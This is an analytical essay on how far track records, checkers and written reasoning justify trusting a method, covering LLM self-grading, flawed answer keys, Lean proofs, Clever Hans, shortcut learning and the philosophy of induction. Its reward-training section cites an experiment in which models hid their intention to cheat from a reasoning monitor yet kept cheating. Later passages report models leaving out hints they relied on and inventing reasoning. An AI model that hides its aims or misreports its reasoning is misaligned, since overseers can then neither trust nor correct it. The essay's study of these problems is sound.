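*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested how ten models judged their own work by asking each to produce something to a specification and then say whether the result met it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" correct, then answered the new question. The researchers adjusted the rate of agreement so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect agreement. On a two-option test, for example, 80% agreement becomes (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

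They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that more often agreed with themselves repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on standard medical questions. They estimated that a model in perfect agreement with itself has roughly three times the odds of repeating a mistake as a model that agrees with itself only at chance level.

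This doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. The pattern comes from comparing only ten models, and a given model's consistency on a medical concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. The link also became much weaker without one of the twelve tests, which measured whether a model would approve an answer with incomplete reasoning. Some models may score well on consistency simply because they tend to say yes. Still, the results give no support for choosing a medical model because it approves its own answers.

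Using a different model as the grader helps only if it makes different mistakes from the model it grades. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite earlier work that found strongly correlated errors among leading models, and other studies in which models favoured their own outputs when grading.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer key made by people can be wrong too. The benchmark τ-bench tests AI agents on simulated customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. Some tasks had wrong answers in the key, and others had ambiguous instructions.

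In the worst case, an agent that handled all 50 tasks properly would get credit for only the 26 sound ones and score 52%. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 sound tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly.

The faulty key had also made the agents look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence on every task and handles every task properly. It could look overconfident by as much as 43 percentage points under the full key, although it is underconfident by 5 points on the sound tasks. Consistency between repeated runs did not reliably improve on the sound tasks, possibly because an agent that gives the same good answer five times fails all five times under a wrong key and still counts as perfectly consistent.

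As methods improve, a disagreement with the answer key becomes more likely to come from an error in the key. If the key is wrong on 5% of tasks and a model on 1%, independently, the key is the one in error in about five in six of the cases where only one of them is wrong. So it makes sense to recheck the tasks that a good model fails. But if reviewers recheck only those, they will remove the errors that lowered the model's score and keep any that raised it. To avoid this bias, they should also recheck a random sample of the tasks that the model passed.

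### When every output can be checked

If someone can check every output independently, the method's own reliability matters much less. Let r be the share of a method's outputs that are correct, and f the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts by mistake. If the checker accepts every correct output, the share of accepted outputs that are correct is

r / (r + (1 − r) × f)

| Method's outputs that are correct | Checker accepts 1 wrong output in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
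|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | above 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 10% | above 99.9% | 91.7% | 52.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

*Each figure is the share of accepted outputs that are correct.*

If a checker is nearly perfect, people can trust the outputs it accepts, even from a method that is wrong 999 times in 1,000, though an unreliable method needs more attempts. But if the checker accepts one in ten wrong outputs, whether people can trust the accepted outputs depends heavily on the method's reliability.

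Mathematics has checkers of the first kind. In Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean version, on 6 October 2026. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on most random inputs. Lean has also certified that proof.

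People can accept the theorems without knowing these systems' track records. If OpenAI's model had produced a thousand bad proofs first, the proof that passed would be no weaker. People have to trust the kernel, but it is far smaller than a language model, programmers can read it, and a separately written program can check the same proof.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might formalise it as the claim that for every N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, such that (p − q)² ≤ 4. That works in ordinary arithmetic, but when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it gives 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so 5 − 11 is 0. Any two different primes above N then satisfy the condition if p is the smaller one. Lean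 would accept a short proof of this statement, but the proof would establish nothing about twin primes.

A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject. If the model that found the proof also wrote the formal statement, and nobody else compared that statement with the original conjecture, the comparison is open to the same objection as Roxanne's. Readers should also check which axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list, because someone can add an unproved assumption as an axiom. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, Aaronson reported in November 2026 that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

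A formal certificate covers only the proof that passed the check. It doesn't show that the model's informal explanation of that proof is right, or that the model's next proof will be. A record of published proofs leaves out the failures, so it doesn't show how reliable the model's unchecked work is.

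## Correct answers reached by guessing, shortcuts or faulty reasoning

Checking that an answer is right doesn't reveal how the method reached it. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, imagines a factory where exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. Two inspectors, Smith and Jones, have a detector for finding the defective ones. Smith ignores it, plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK". Jones tests each widget carefully but misjudges 0.3% of both the sound and the defective ones. When the manager threatens his job, Smith correctly protests that he is right more often than Jones, since his stamp is wrong on only 0.1% of widgets.

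| | Smith | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Sound widgets passed | 100% | 99.7% |
| Defective widgets caught | 0% | 99.7% |
| Chance that a widget stamped "OK" is defective | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 332,000 |

*The last row follows from Adler's figures.*

Smith is accurate only because defects are rare, just as the program that calls every patient healthy is accurate only because few patients are sick. He is as likely to pass a defective widget as a sound one, so his "OK" stamp is no evidence that a widget is sound. Jones is 332 times as likely to pass a sound widget as a defective one. If the defect rate rose to one in a hundred, Smith's accuracy would fall to 99%, while Jones's would stay at 99.7%.

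Smith also offers to bet, at even odds, that he is right whenever the two disagree. In a million widgets, Jones rejects 997 of the 1,000 defective ones but also 2,997 sound ones, so Smith would win about three bets in four. Jones's rejections are still useful in a way that Smith's stamps are not, because they show the factory which widgets to recheck. The factory has a slow but almost infallible way of checking a widget. By applying it to the 3,994 widgets that Jones rejects, about 0.4% of its output, the factory would find nearly every defect.

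Adler uses the example of Smith and Jones against process reliabilism. Smith's process yields a higher share of true beliefs than Jones's, yet Jones can know that a particular widget is sound and Smith can't, because Smith would have passed it even if it had been defective. A reliabilist might reply that a good process must judge each case on its merits. Adler answers that this reply concedes that something matters besides the share of true beliefs.

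A third inspector, Brown, uses the detector and combines its reading with the defect rate using Bayes' theorem. When the detector reads "OK", Brown can be 99.9997% confident that the widget is sound. When it reads "defective", there is still a 75% chance that the widget is sound. If Brown had to stamp the likelier verdict each time, he would stamp every widget "OK", as Smith does. Counting correct stamps would not distinguish Brown from Smith, although Brown knows which widgets are worth checking again.

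### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans appeared to read, do arithmetic and name musical notes, tapping out his answers with a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and believed in his abilities. In September 1904, a group that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf reported finding no tricks. Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments he describes in *Clever Hans* (1907).

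Pfungst began by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he showed Hans numbers on cards that nobody else could see. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so neither man knew the sum. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that tiredness or confusion in the horse couldn't explain the failures.

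| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans evidently needed something from the questioner, so Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out whether it was something he saw. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly couldn't. In many earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Von Osten counted these as trials in which Hans couldn't see, which gave the misleading result that he answered about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner.

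Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten unknowingly jerked his head up slightly, and Hans stopped. Other questioners did the same. Observers with stopwatches confirmed that the questioner's head usually moved before the horse reacted, though they had trouble timing von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst could make Hans tap any number by deliberately moving his own head, and make him fail by keeping still.

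Before these experiments, Hans had answered many questions correctly, and people who suspected fraud had looked for it and found none. But nearly all of those answers came when somebody he could see knew the answer. A horse that could add and a horse that responded to people's head movements would both have done well under those conditions, so more correct answers of the same kind could not have shown which one Hans was. The 31 sums whose answers nobody else knew showed that he was not adding, because a horse that could add would have got most of them right and Hans did not.

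### Shortcuts in machine learning

Programs that learn from examples can succeed much as Hans did, by relying on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the tested cases but may not elsewhere. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) recount the example of a program that learned to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stood on grass and most of the camels in deserts, so the program relied on the background and tended to call a cow on sand a camel.

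*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that come from how people collected the data. Waterbirds spend more time near water than other birds do, but a photographer's signature might appear mostly on pictures of waterbirds only because of who supplied the pictures. Either kind of correlation will also appear in a test set taken from the same collection, so a program that relies on it will do well on the test, even if nobody has reused the test or leaked the answers.

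In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained image models on chest X-rays after blacking out a rectangle that contained the lungs. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On X-rays masked the same way, the models scored at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and at least 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple models given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the angle of the X-ray scored 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia. A radiology resident with five years' experience looked at images without lungs that contained 35 cases of disease and found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that the mask hadn't covered.

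Models trained on whole X-rays also did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs. Some of the information they used may have been relevant, since some signs of disease lie at the edge of the lungs or outside them. But the models also used some features with no medical role, such as pacemakers, which they treated as a sign of an enlarged heart. Patients with enlarged hearts often have pacemakers, but pacemakers don't enlarge the heart.

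When Sourget and colleagues tested their models on whole X-rays from another collection, the models trained on images with the lungs removed scored between 0.52 and 0.58 for the five conditions, close to guessing. Their shortcuts may have been specific to the first collection, but these models had also never been trained on whole X-rays. Models trained only on the lungs did about as badly for several conditions, so removing the surroundings was not enough to make a model work on another collection.

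A shortcut can also lie inside the part of the image a doctor would examine. The same researchers trained models to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise partly from the proportions of the optic disc at the back of the eye. With the disc hidden, the models did little better than guessing, as they should. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups of images, a model trained on the disc alone separated the groups perfectly. It was apparently responding to the size of the disc, which doesn't indicate glaucoma by itself.

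### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

Language models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, so researchers can check these written steps, called a trace, as well as the answer. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, collected 10,734 traces from three small models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions covered school mathematics, general science and facts that the model had to combine from several sources. Three larger language models graded each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8. By this measure, 50% of Mistral's correct answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's had flawed traces.

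Those percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. A trace with one wrong step out of four averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a trace with one wrong step out of five averages 0.8 and passes. The graders agreed fairly well, but they could share the same mistakes. Because the headline figures cover only correct answers, they don't show whether wrong answers come with worse reasoning. If the flaws were just as common behind wrong answers, a correct answer would be no evidence of sound reasoning.

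Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, compare the reasoning behind correct and wrong answers. They had a model called Nemotron-3-Super attempt each of the 30 problems in a 2026 mathematics competition 64 times, and 80% of the 1,920 reasoning traces reached the right answer. A panel of other language models then looked for defects in the reasoning and rated how serious they were. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.17 fatal defects, compared with 2.31 for traces with wrong answers.

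| Final answer | No defect found | At least one defect found |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1,536 traces) | 1,031 | 505 |
| Wrong (384 traces) | 12 | 372 |

*The count leaves out defects that the panel rated as neutral.*

The panel found no defect in 54% of these traces. The share was 67% among traces with correct answers and 3% among those with wrong answers. A correct answer is therefore only moderate evidence of sound reasoning, while a wrong answer is much stronger evidence that the reasoning went wrong somewhere.

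A trace with a fatal defect can still end in the right answer. Blind guessing is an unlikely explanation in this competition, because answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model may have corrected the mistake, or it may have found a pattern and stated it without proof. On a four-option test, a wrong argument that leads to a random option will give the right answer a quarter of the time. A right answer is therefore better evidence of a sound argument when a faulty one has fewer ways to reach it.

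The panel may also have flagged sound steps. When a similar panel reviewed mathematical solutions that people had checked step by step, about one in five of the steps it flagged had been judged sound by those people. Real defects are presumably rarer in traces with correct answers, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of the flags there. Still, the panel's comments seem to be informative. Nemotron corrected 146 of the 372 flagged wrong answers on a second attempt when given only the location of the defects, and 181 when also given a description of each one.

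Models often appear to reach correct answers despite mistakes in their reasoning. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, analysed 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models and recorded how often a model got the right answer although its trace contained a failure, such as an invalid inference or a skipped step. On one set of mathematics problems, models trained to reason at length did so 41% of the time, compared with 18% for ordinary models. On a logic test, ordinary models had the higher rate, at 25% against 11%. However, the model that labelled the failures had access to the correct answers, which may have made it less likely to identify failures in traces that ended correctly.

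### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The difference between a right answer and sound reasoning matters in training models as well as in testing them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of attempt that got a high reward more likely. If a correct final answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof, and training reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. In *SEVA* (2026), which describes a fact-checking system, a correct verdict with poor reasoning gets 1.0 under this all-or-nothing rule but only about 0.28 when the reward also depends on the reasoning.

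In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding final answers with rewarding individual steps on mathematical word problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), they found that rewarding only the answers required less labelling but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while feedback on steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. The next year, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on individual steps. They showed that feedback on steps can improve performance on mathematical problems, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

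Having people judge each step is slow and expensive, so developers have looked for automatic substitutes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one in which a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If a step contains an arithmetic error, but the model corrects it and reaches the right answer in six of eight continuations, the faulty step scores 0.75. A correct step in a hard proof might score 0.25 because the model usually makes mistakes afterwards. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a step isn't necessarily correct just because a model can reach a correct answer from it.

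Developers can instead train a model to judge each step, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such judges can be biased and that the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes. A reward for the final answer is much harder to exploit if the answer checker is trustworthy. Rewarding the reasoning can also make it less informative. In an experiment cited by *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), strong training pressure led models to hide their intention to cheat from a second model that read their reasoning, but they kept cheating.

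Neither rewarding answers alone nor rewarding steps as well has become standard. DeepSeek trained its R1 model by rewarding answers alone. OpenAI is believed to reward steps as well, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but it hasn't published its training recipe. Much recent work tries to combine the two. One method for training models to program rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so a model can't earn that reward with a persuasive argument for a wrong result. Another, called TIPS, trains a model to judge whether a solution's final answer is right and rewards it only for that verdict. This training can also make the model better at checking steps, because checking them helps it reach the right verdict.

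If shortcuts fail often enough in training, sound reasoning will receive more reward, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always encourage careless reasoning. *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, which experiments with small models, still described the effect of adding rewards for reasoning steps as an open question in July 2026.

### What written reasoning reveals

Judging a model by its written steps makes sense only if those steps are related to how it reached the answer. In an example from Advani, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gives the product as 12. That is correct for 15% of 80, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the answer can't have come from the multiplication as written. The model may have reached 12 by a sound process and written a faulty explanation for it.

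Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard that requires the explanation to identify every factor that made an important difference and correctly describe how those factors worked together.

The usual test of a model's explanation is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B but never mentions the hint, its explanation has left out something that affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned using it less than 20% of the time. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found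 cases in which it had invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

However, a trace that omits a hint isn't necessarily false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an argument by Zaman and Srivastava that the trace may only be incomplete, because the model had limited space to write it. People also leave influences out of their explanations, and what remains can still be accurate.

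*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. It also cites work showing that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Researchers can test whether a model relies on its reasoning by inserting a mistake into one step and seeing whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model wasn't relying on that step. Researchers can also change the factor the model said was decisive. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's low income, for example, raising the income should change its decision. *Position* (2026) proposes using this second kind of test to train models to explain themselves more faithfully.

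Convincing explanations can even describe evidence that doesn't exist. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini questions about images from six well-known tests, but left out the images. The models described the missing images in detail and still achieved, on average, 70–80% of their usual scores. Random guessing explains part of this, since it would give a model that normally gets 60% on a four-option test 42% of its usual score. But GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess, so it was apparently using more clues in the wording when it behaved as though it could see one.

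Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without ever giving it the images. On new test questions, it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. Neither a high score nor a detailed description of an X-ray is therefore good evidence that a model has examined one. The result doesn't show that the larger models ignore images when they have them, since their scores did rise with images.

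Written reasoning is probably most informative on problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. It is less informative when the model can recall the answer or infer it from the wording, which is also when people most need to know that the model is taking a shortcut. Even giving a model the answer may have little effect on the quality of its reasoning. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the answer and found no consistent improvement in how well they detected faulty steps or in the quality of their written reasoning.

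### When a shortcut is no defect

If a shortcut works in every case where people will use the method, it is hard to see what is wrong with it. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Bright nights don't cause high tides, but the moon's phase affects both, so a program might predict tides fairly well from how bright the nights are. Because the correlation is stable, a sailor could rely on it.

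A result in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows when a shortcut does harm. Let y be the correct value, h the program's prediction, and h̄ the average of its predictions over all values of the shortcut feature, with the relevant features held fixed. Writing E for the average over the cases in which people use the program,

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

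The last term is the extra error from relying on the shortcut. If the shortcut pushes predictions up by 2 in half the cases and down by 2 in the other half, it adds 4 to the average squared error. But the equation holds only if, in use, the shortcut gives no information about y beyond what the relevant features give. If the shortcut is still informative, as moonlight is about tides, removing it can make predictions worse.

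So the objection is correct about accuracy, but people want more than accuracy from a method. Bell and Wang describe a program that looked for pneumonia in X-rays from three American hospitals and learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The hospitals positioned the token differently and had different rates of pneumonia. Even if these practices never changed, the token would help the program only as the defect rate helps Smith, by indicating how common pneumonia was at the patient's hospital. It wouldn't indicate which of two patients there had it.

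Other shortcuts work across different settings but fail in the cases where a method is most needed. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists chest drains among the features that programs have used to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so this correlation is likely to hold in any hospital. But most patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, and the program is most needed for patients without one. Clever Hans had the same limitation. The horse was nearly always right when he could see someone who knew the answer, but that person didn't need his help.

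## Whether a track record is enough without knowing how the method works

Suppose a method has been right thousands of times, nobody has hidden its failures, independent checks have confirmed its outputs, and nobody has found a shortcut behind them. People still disagree about whether that is enough to trust it with the next case. Some say it isn't, because past success predicts future success only if whatever produced it is still at work, and the record alone doesn't show that it is. Others say people can properly rely on a method whose workings they can't understand if they have good evidence that it is reliable.

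### Why past success might not carry over

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that a record is never enough by itself. They work on AI safety, and they are answering colleagues who think that the way to choose rules for forming beliefs and making decisions is to pick the ones that "win". If winning means having worked well so far, their argument runs roughly as follows:

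1. A method's past success is a reason to expect more success only if there is some reason to think that similar mechanisms will be at work.
2. That reason can't consist entirely of past successes, because the same question arises about them.
3. So it must rest partly on principles that people accept for something other than their results.

Gut feelings about other people's character are often right, which is unsurprising given what we know of psychology. We have no comparable explanation for why gut feelings about share prices would be right. So a manager whose instincts were right about her last ten colleagues has little reason to trust her instincts about shares.

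Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, borrows a more extreme case from Quine and Ullian. Every minute of his life so far has been followed by another, but he doesn't conclude that he is immortal. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software that has never failed shows how badly a record alone can mislead here. After a time t₀ without failure, it puts the chance of surviving a further time t at t₀ / (t + t₀). This gives a 40-year-old a 40/90, or 44%, chance of living another 50 years, and a 90-year-old a 90/140, or 64%, chance. The 90-year-old's chance should be lower, but the formula assumes a constant risk of failure, and people's risk of dying rises as they age.

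A defender of track records can reply that correcting this mistake didn't require biology. People had learned that the old die sooner by seeing others die, so a wider record corrected a narrower one. Clifton and DiGiovanni would answer that someone still had to decide that other people's lives were the right comparison. Even a forecaster who only looks up how often something happened in similar cases must choose which cases are similar, and that choice depends on beliefs, perhaps very vague ones, about whether similar mechanisms produced those cases.

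This seems right, but it makes their requirement easy to meet. Anyone who expects to age roughly as other people do has the necessary belief, without knowing anything about cells. The argument rules out trusting a method only because of a count of its successes, but it doesn't rule out trusting a method that nobody understands in detail.

The belief about similarity can matter more than the count. Suppose a program reads scans correctly 95% of the time at one hospital, and a second hospital wants to use it. If the second hospital's scans differ in some way that matters, the program will be right only 60% of the time. Let s be the probability that they don't differ in such a way. The program's expected accuracy at the second hospital is then

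0.95 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s)

which is 91.5% if s is 0.9 and 77.5% if s is 0.5. Another million readings at the first hospital would make the figure of 95% more exact, but they wouldn't change s.

If the program has already moved to five new hospitals and kept its accuracy each time, an observer who initially knew nothing about such moves would put the chance that the sixth goes equally well at 6/7, or about 86%. But this calculation treats the sixth move as the same kind of event as the first five. If those were all to large city hospitals and the sixth is to a rural clinic with older machines, somebody has to judge whether the difference matters. A record of moves from city to country would help, but somebody would still have to judge whether this clinic is similar enough to the ones in that record. This is the regress Clifton and DiGiovanni have in mind. Because of it, past successes are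 evidence but can't be the whole justification.

### Hume's circle

The regress is closely related to a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. *Crossing Levels* (Henderson 2023) sets it out with Hume's example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. This inference assumes that nature will continue as before. Nobody can prove that by logic alone, because supposing that nature will change involves no contradiction. Nor can anyone support it by citing nature's past uniformity, because inferring the future from the past already assumes that nature will continue as before. Anyone who argues that a method will be reliable because it has been faces the same dilemma.

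If circular support were acceptable, very bad methods could have it too. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined someone who always expects the opposite of what experience suggests. This person's predictions have nearly always failed, so by the same rule the person should expect them to succeed from now on.

Clifton and DiGiovanni make a similar point about Occam's razor, the principle that we should give less weight to hypotheses with more kinds of basic entity or more complicated laws. Scientists have used it successfully. But the hypothesis that the razor works until the end of 2030 and then stops fits that record just as well as the hypothesis that it will keep working. The obvious objection, that the first hypothesis is needlessly complicated, relies on the razor itself. They take the example, with a different date, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They think people accept such principles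 because, on reflection, they can't bring themselves to deny them.

One reader of Clifton and DiGiovanni's essay replied that these principles are pragmatic after all. We adopted them because experience suggested that they lead to correct conclusions, and we would drop any that didn't. People probably would eventually give up a principle that kept failing, but this shows only that results can count against a principle. People need some principle for learning from experience before they can treat past failures as a warning about the next case. And the version of the razor that expires in 2030 will pass every test until then.

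Lipton's reply is more thorough. He concedes that no argument from experience will persuade a sceptic who refuses to learn from experience, but such an argument may still be useful to everyone else. He distinguishes this kind of argument from what he calls self-certification, which is Roxanne's mistake of using a gauge to check itself. We can compare our past predictions with what happened, and we might have found that they were usually wrong.

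Lipton counts an inference as good if the person would not have drawn the conclusion had it been false, a condition philosophers call tracking. A thermometer reading of 20 degrees passes this test because the thermometer would have shown something else if the temperature had been different. Roxanne's conclusion fails because she would have reached it even if her gauge were broken. Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Lipton thinks that inferring its reliability from its past success may pass the test, because we would probably have noticed by now if induction were generally unreliable.

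He illustrates the idea with "persistence forecasting", which predicts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. A meteorologist he met on a hiking trip told him that it still compared well with more sophisticated techniques. We can sensibly judge how well the method will do from its past results, even though expecting it to perform as before is itself a kind of persistence forecast.

Lipton shows that a track record can be evidence without a vicious circle, provided that past results track future ones. The record may not settle whether they do. For example, five hundred green emeralds would have looked the same even if every emerald found after 2030 were going to be blue. Lipton accepts that background beliefs help us judge what tracks what, so his view is close to that of Clifton and DiGiovanni, who require some belief about mechanisms. They differ mainly over what supports those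 beliefs.

### The track record of science

Lipton applies the tracking test to two arguments about science as a whole. The first is that successful theories are probably true, because it would be a miracle if false theories made so many accurate predictions. The second, pessimistic argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains, is that the history of science is full of theories that made successful predictions and later proved false, so today's theories will probably prove false too.

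Lipton rejects the argument from miracles, the claim that a theory's accurate predictions would be a miracle if the theory were not at least approximately true. He argues that scientists already counted those predictions as evidence when they accepted the theory, so the argument adds nothing new. He also argues that rival theories that make the same predictions would explain the success equally well.

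He answers the pessimist with the example of Kepler's theory that the planets move in ellipses, which came after a series of false theories. Earlier astronomers would have had the same data and made the same mistakes whether or not Kepler was right, so their mistakes are little evidence either way. By contrast, an acquaintance's frequent lies are evidence about his honesty, because an honest person wouldn't have told them. Scientists make progress by proposing theories and discarding the ones that fail, so we should expect a series of discarded theories even from a process that will eventually reach the truth. Scientists also have far more data and better instruments than they used to.

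This is a good answer, although a pessimist can still ask how many failures are too many. Lipton admits it is far from clear whether science should have reached the truth by now. But he can dismiss the record of failures only because he knows how scientists work. Someone who saw only the false statements, without knowing who made them or why, couldn't tell the scientists from the liar.

John Worrall, who replied to Lipton in the same volume, argued that Lipton's endorsement of even the strongest arguments from science's record is remarkably weak, and he blamed the reliabilism behind it. His complaint has some merit. Lipton concludes that the record supports induction if it tracks induction's reliability, but he offers little help to someone who wants to know whether it does.

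Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, later made a related objection to the philosopher John Norton, who holds that every sound induction depends on facts about its particular subject and needs no universal rule. Worrall argues that these local inductions must involve general principles, which need support of their own, so the old problem returns. He prefers a sophisticated form of the view that scientists propose general theories, deduce predictions from them and test those predictions. On that view, a record of successes helps to test a theory, and scientists then use the theory to make the forecast.

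### Following the method that has done best

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to defend following successful methods without assuming that nature is uniform. He builds on an idea of Hans Reichenbach's. If a doctor tells a gravely ill patient that an operation may not help but is the only thing that could, the patient has good reason to have it. Similarly, Schurz tries to show only that a certain way of using track records is the best available, not that induction is reliable.

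He calls it meta-induction. Suppose a weather service and an astrologer each forecast every day whether it will rain. A meta-inductivist keeps score and announces a weighted average of their forecasts, giving more weight to whoever has done better. In the version with the strongest guarantee, the weight of a method with S successes after n predictions is proportional to

exp(S × √(8 ln(m) / (n + 1)))

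where m is the number of methods. If the service has been right on 8 days out of 10 and the astrologer on 5, the service gets 89% of the weight. If the scores are 80 and 50 after 100 days, it gets 99.9%.

Now suppose that nature changes, and from day 101 the astrologer is always right and the service always wrong. Their scores are level on day 130, and after that the astrologer gets more weight. Mathematicians have proved that, whatever happens in the world, the meta-inductivist's success rate after n predictions will fall short of the best available method's by no more than about

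1.77 × √(ln(m) / n)

The proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so Hume's circle doesn't threaten it.

The guarantee is only that the meta-inductivist will do about as well as the best method available. If every method is right only half the time, the meta-inductivist may be right only about half the time too. The guarantee is therefore a reason to follow the method with the best record, but not a reason to believe its next output.

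The guarantee also depends on which methods the meta-inductivist considers. A rule could copy the weather service's forecasts up to today and reverse them from tomorrow. It would have the same record as the service, so the two would get equal weight and their combined forecast for tomorrow would be fifty-fifty. Schurz points out that nobody has ever used such rules. He also relies on a proof that a suitable form of meta-induction eventually does about as well as any combination of the listed methods that doesn't switch between them too often. That helps in the long run, but a person who leaves the reversing rule off the list today does so because it seems arbitrary, not because of its results.

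Ordinary induction has in fact been much more successful than astrology and other rivals, so meta-induction favours it, and Schurz concludes that we are justified in favouring it too. Henderson reports a narrower conclusion from Tom Sterkenburg, that if induction has done so much better that it gets nearly all the weight, we are justified in using it now but not as a general policy, since the meta-inductivist would abandon it if it began to fail.

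Henderson denies even this. Two methods can make the same prediction when only one of them is justified, as when a coin flip happens to match a careful scientist's prediction. Meta-induction's agreement with ordinary induction isn't quite that accidental, because meta-induction copies induction for its successes. Henderson replies that this gets the direction of justification wrong. Meta-induction succeeds by copying successful methods, while induction succeeds, if it does, because of how the world is structured. Someone who only wants tomorrow's forecast could avoid the dispute by following meta-induction itself.

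In *Identification and Indetermination*, Bakshi finds two more problems in this further step and cites Sterkenburg's criticism that the basic proof does not cover a growing list of methods. Schurz has a version of the proof that does, as long as the list grows more slowly than exponentially.

### Results nobody can see and mistakes nobody can undo

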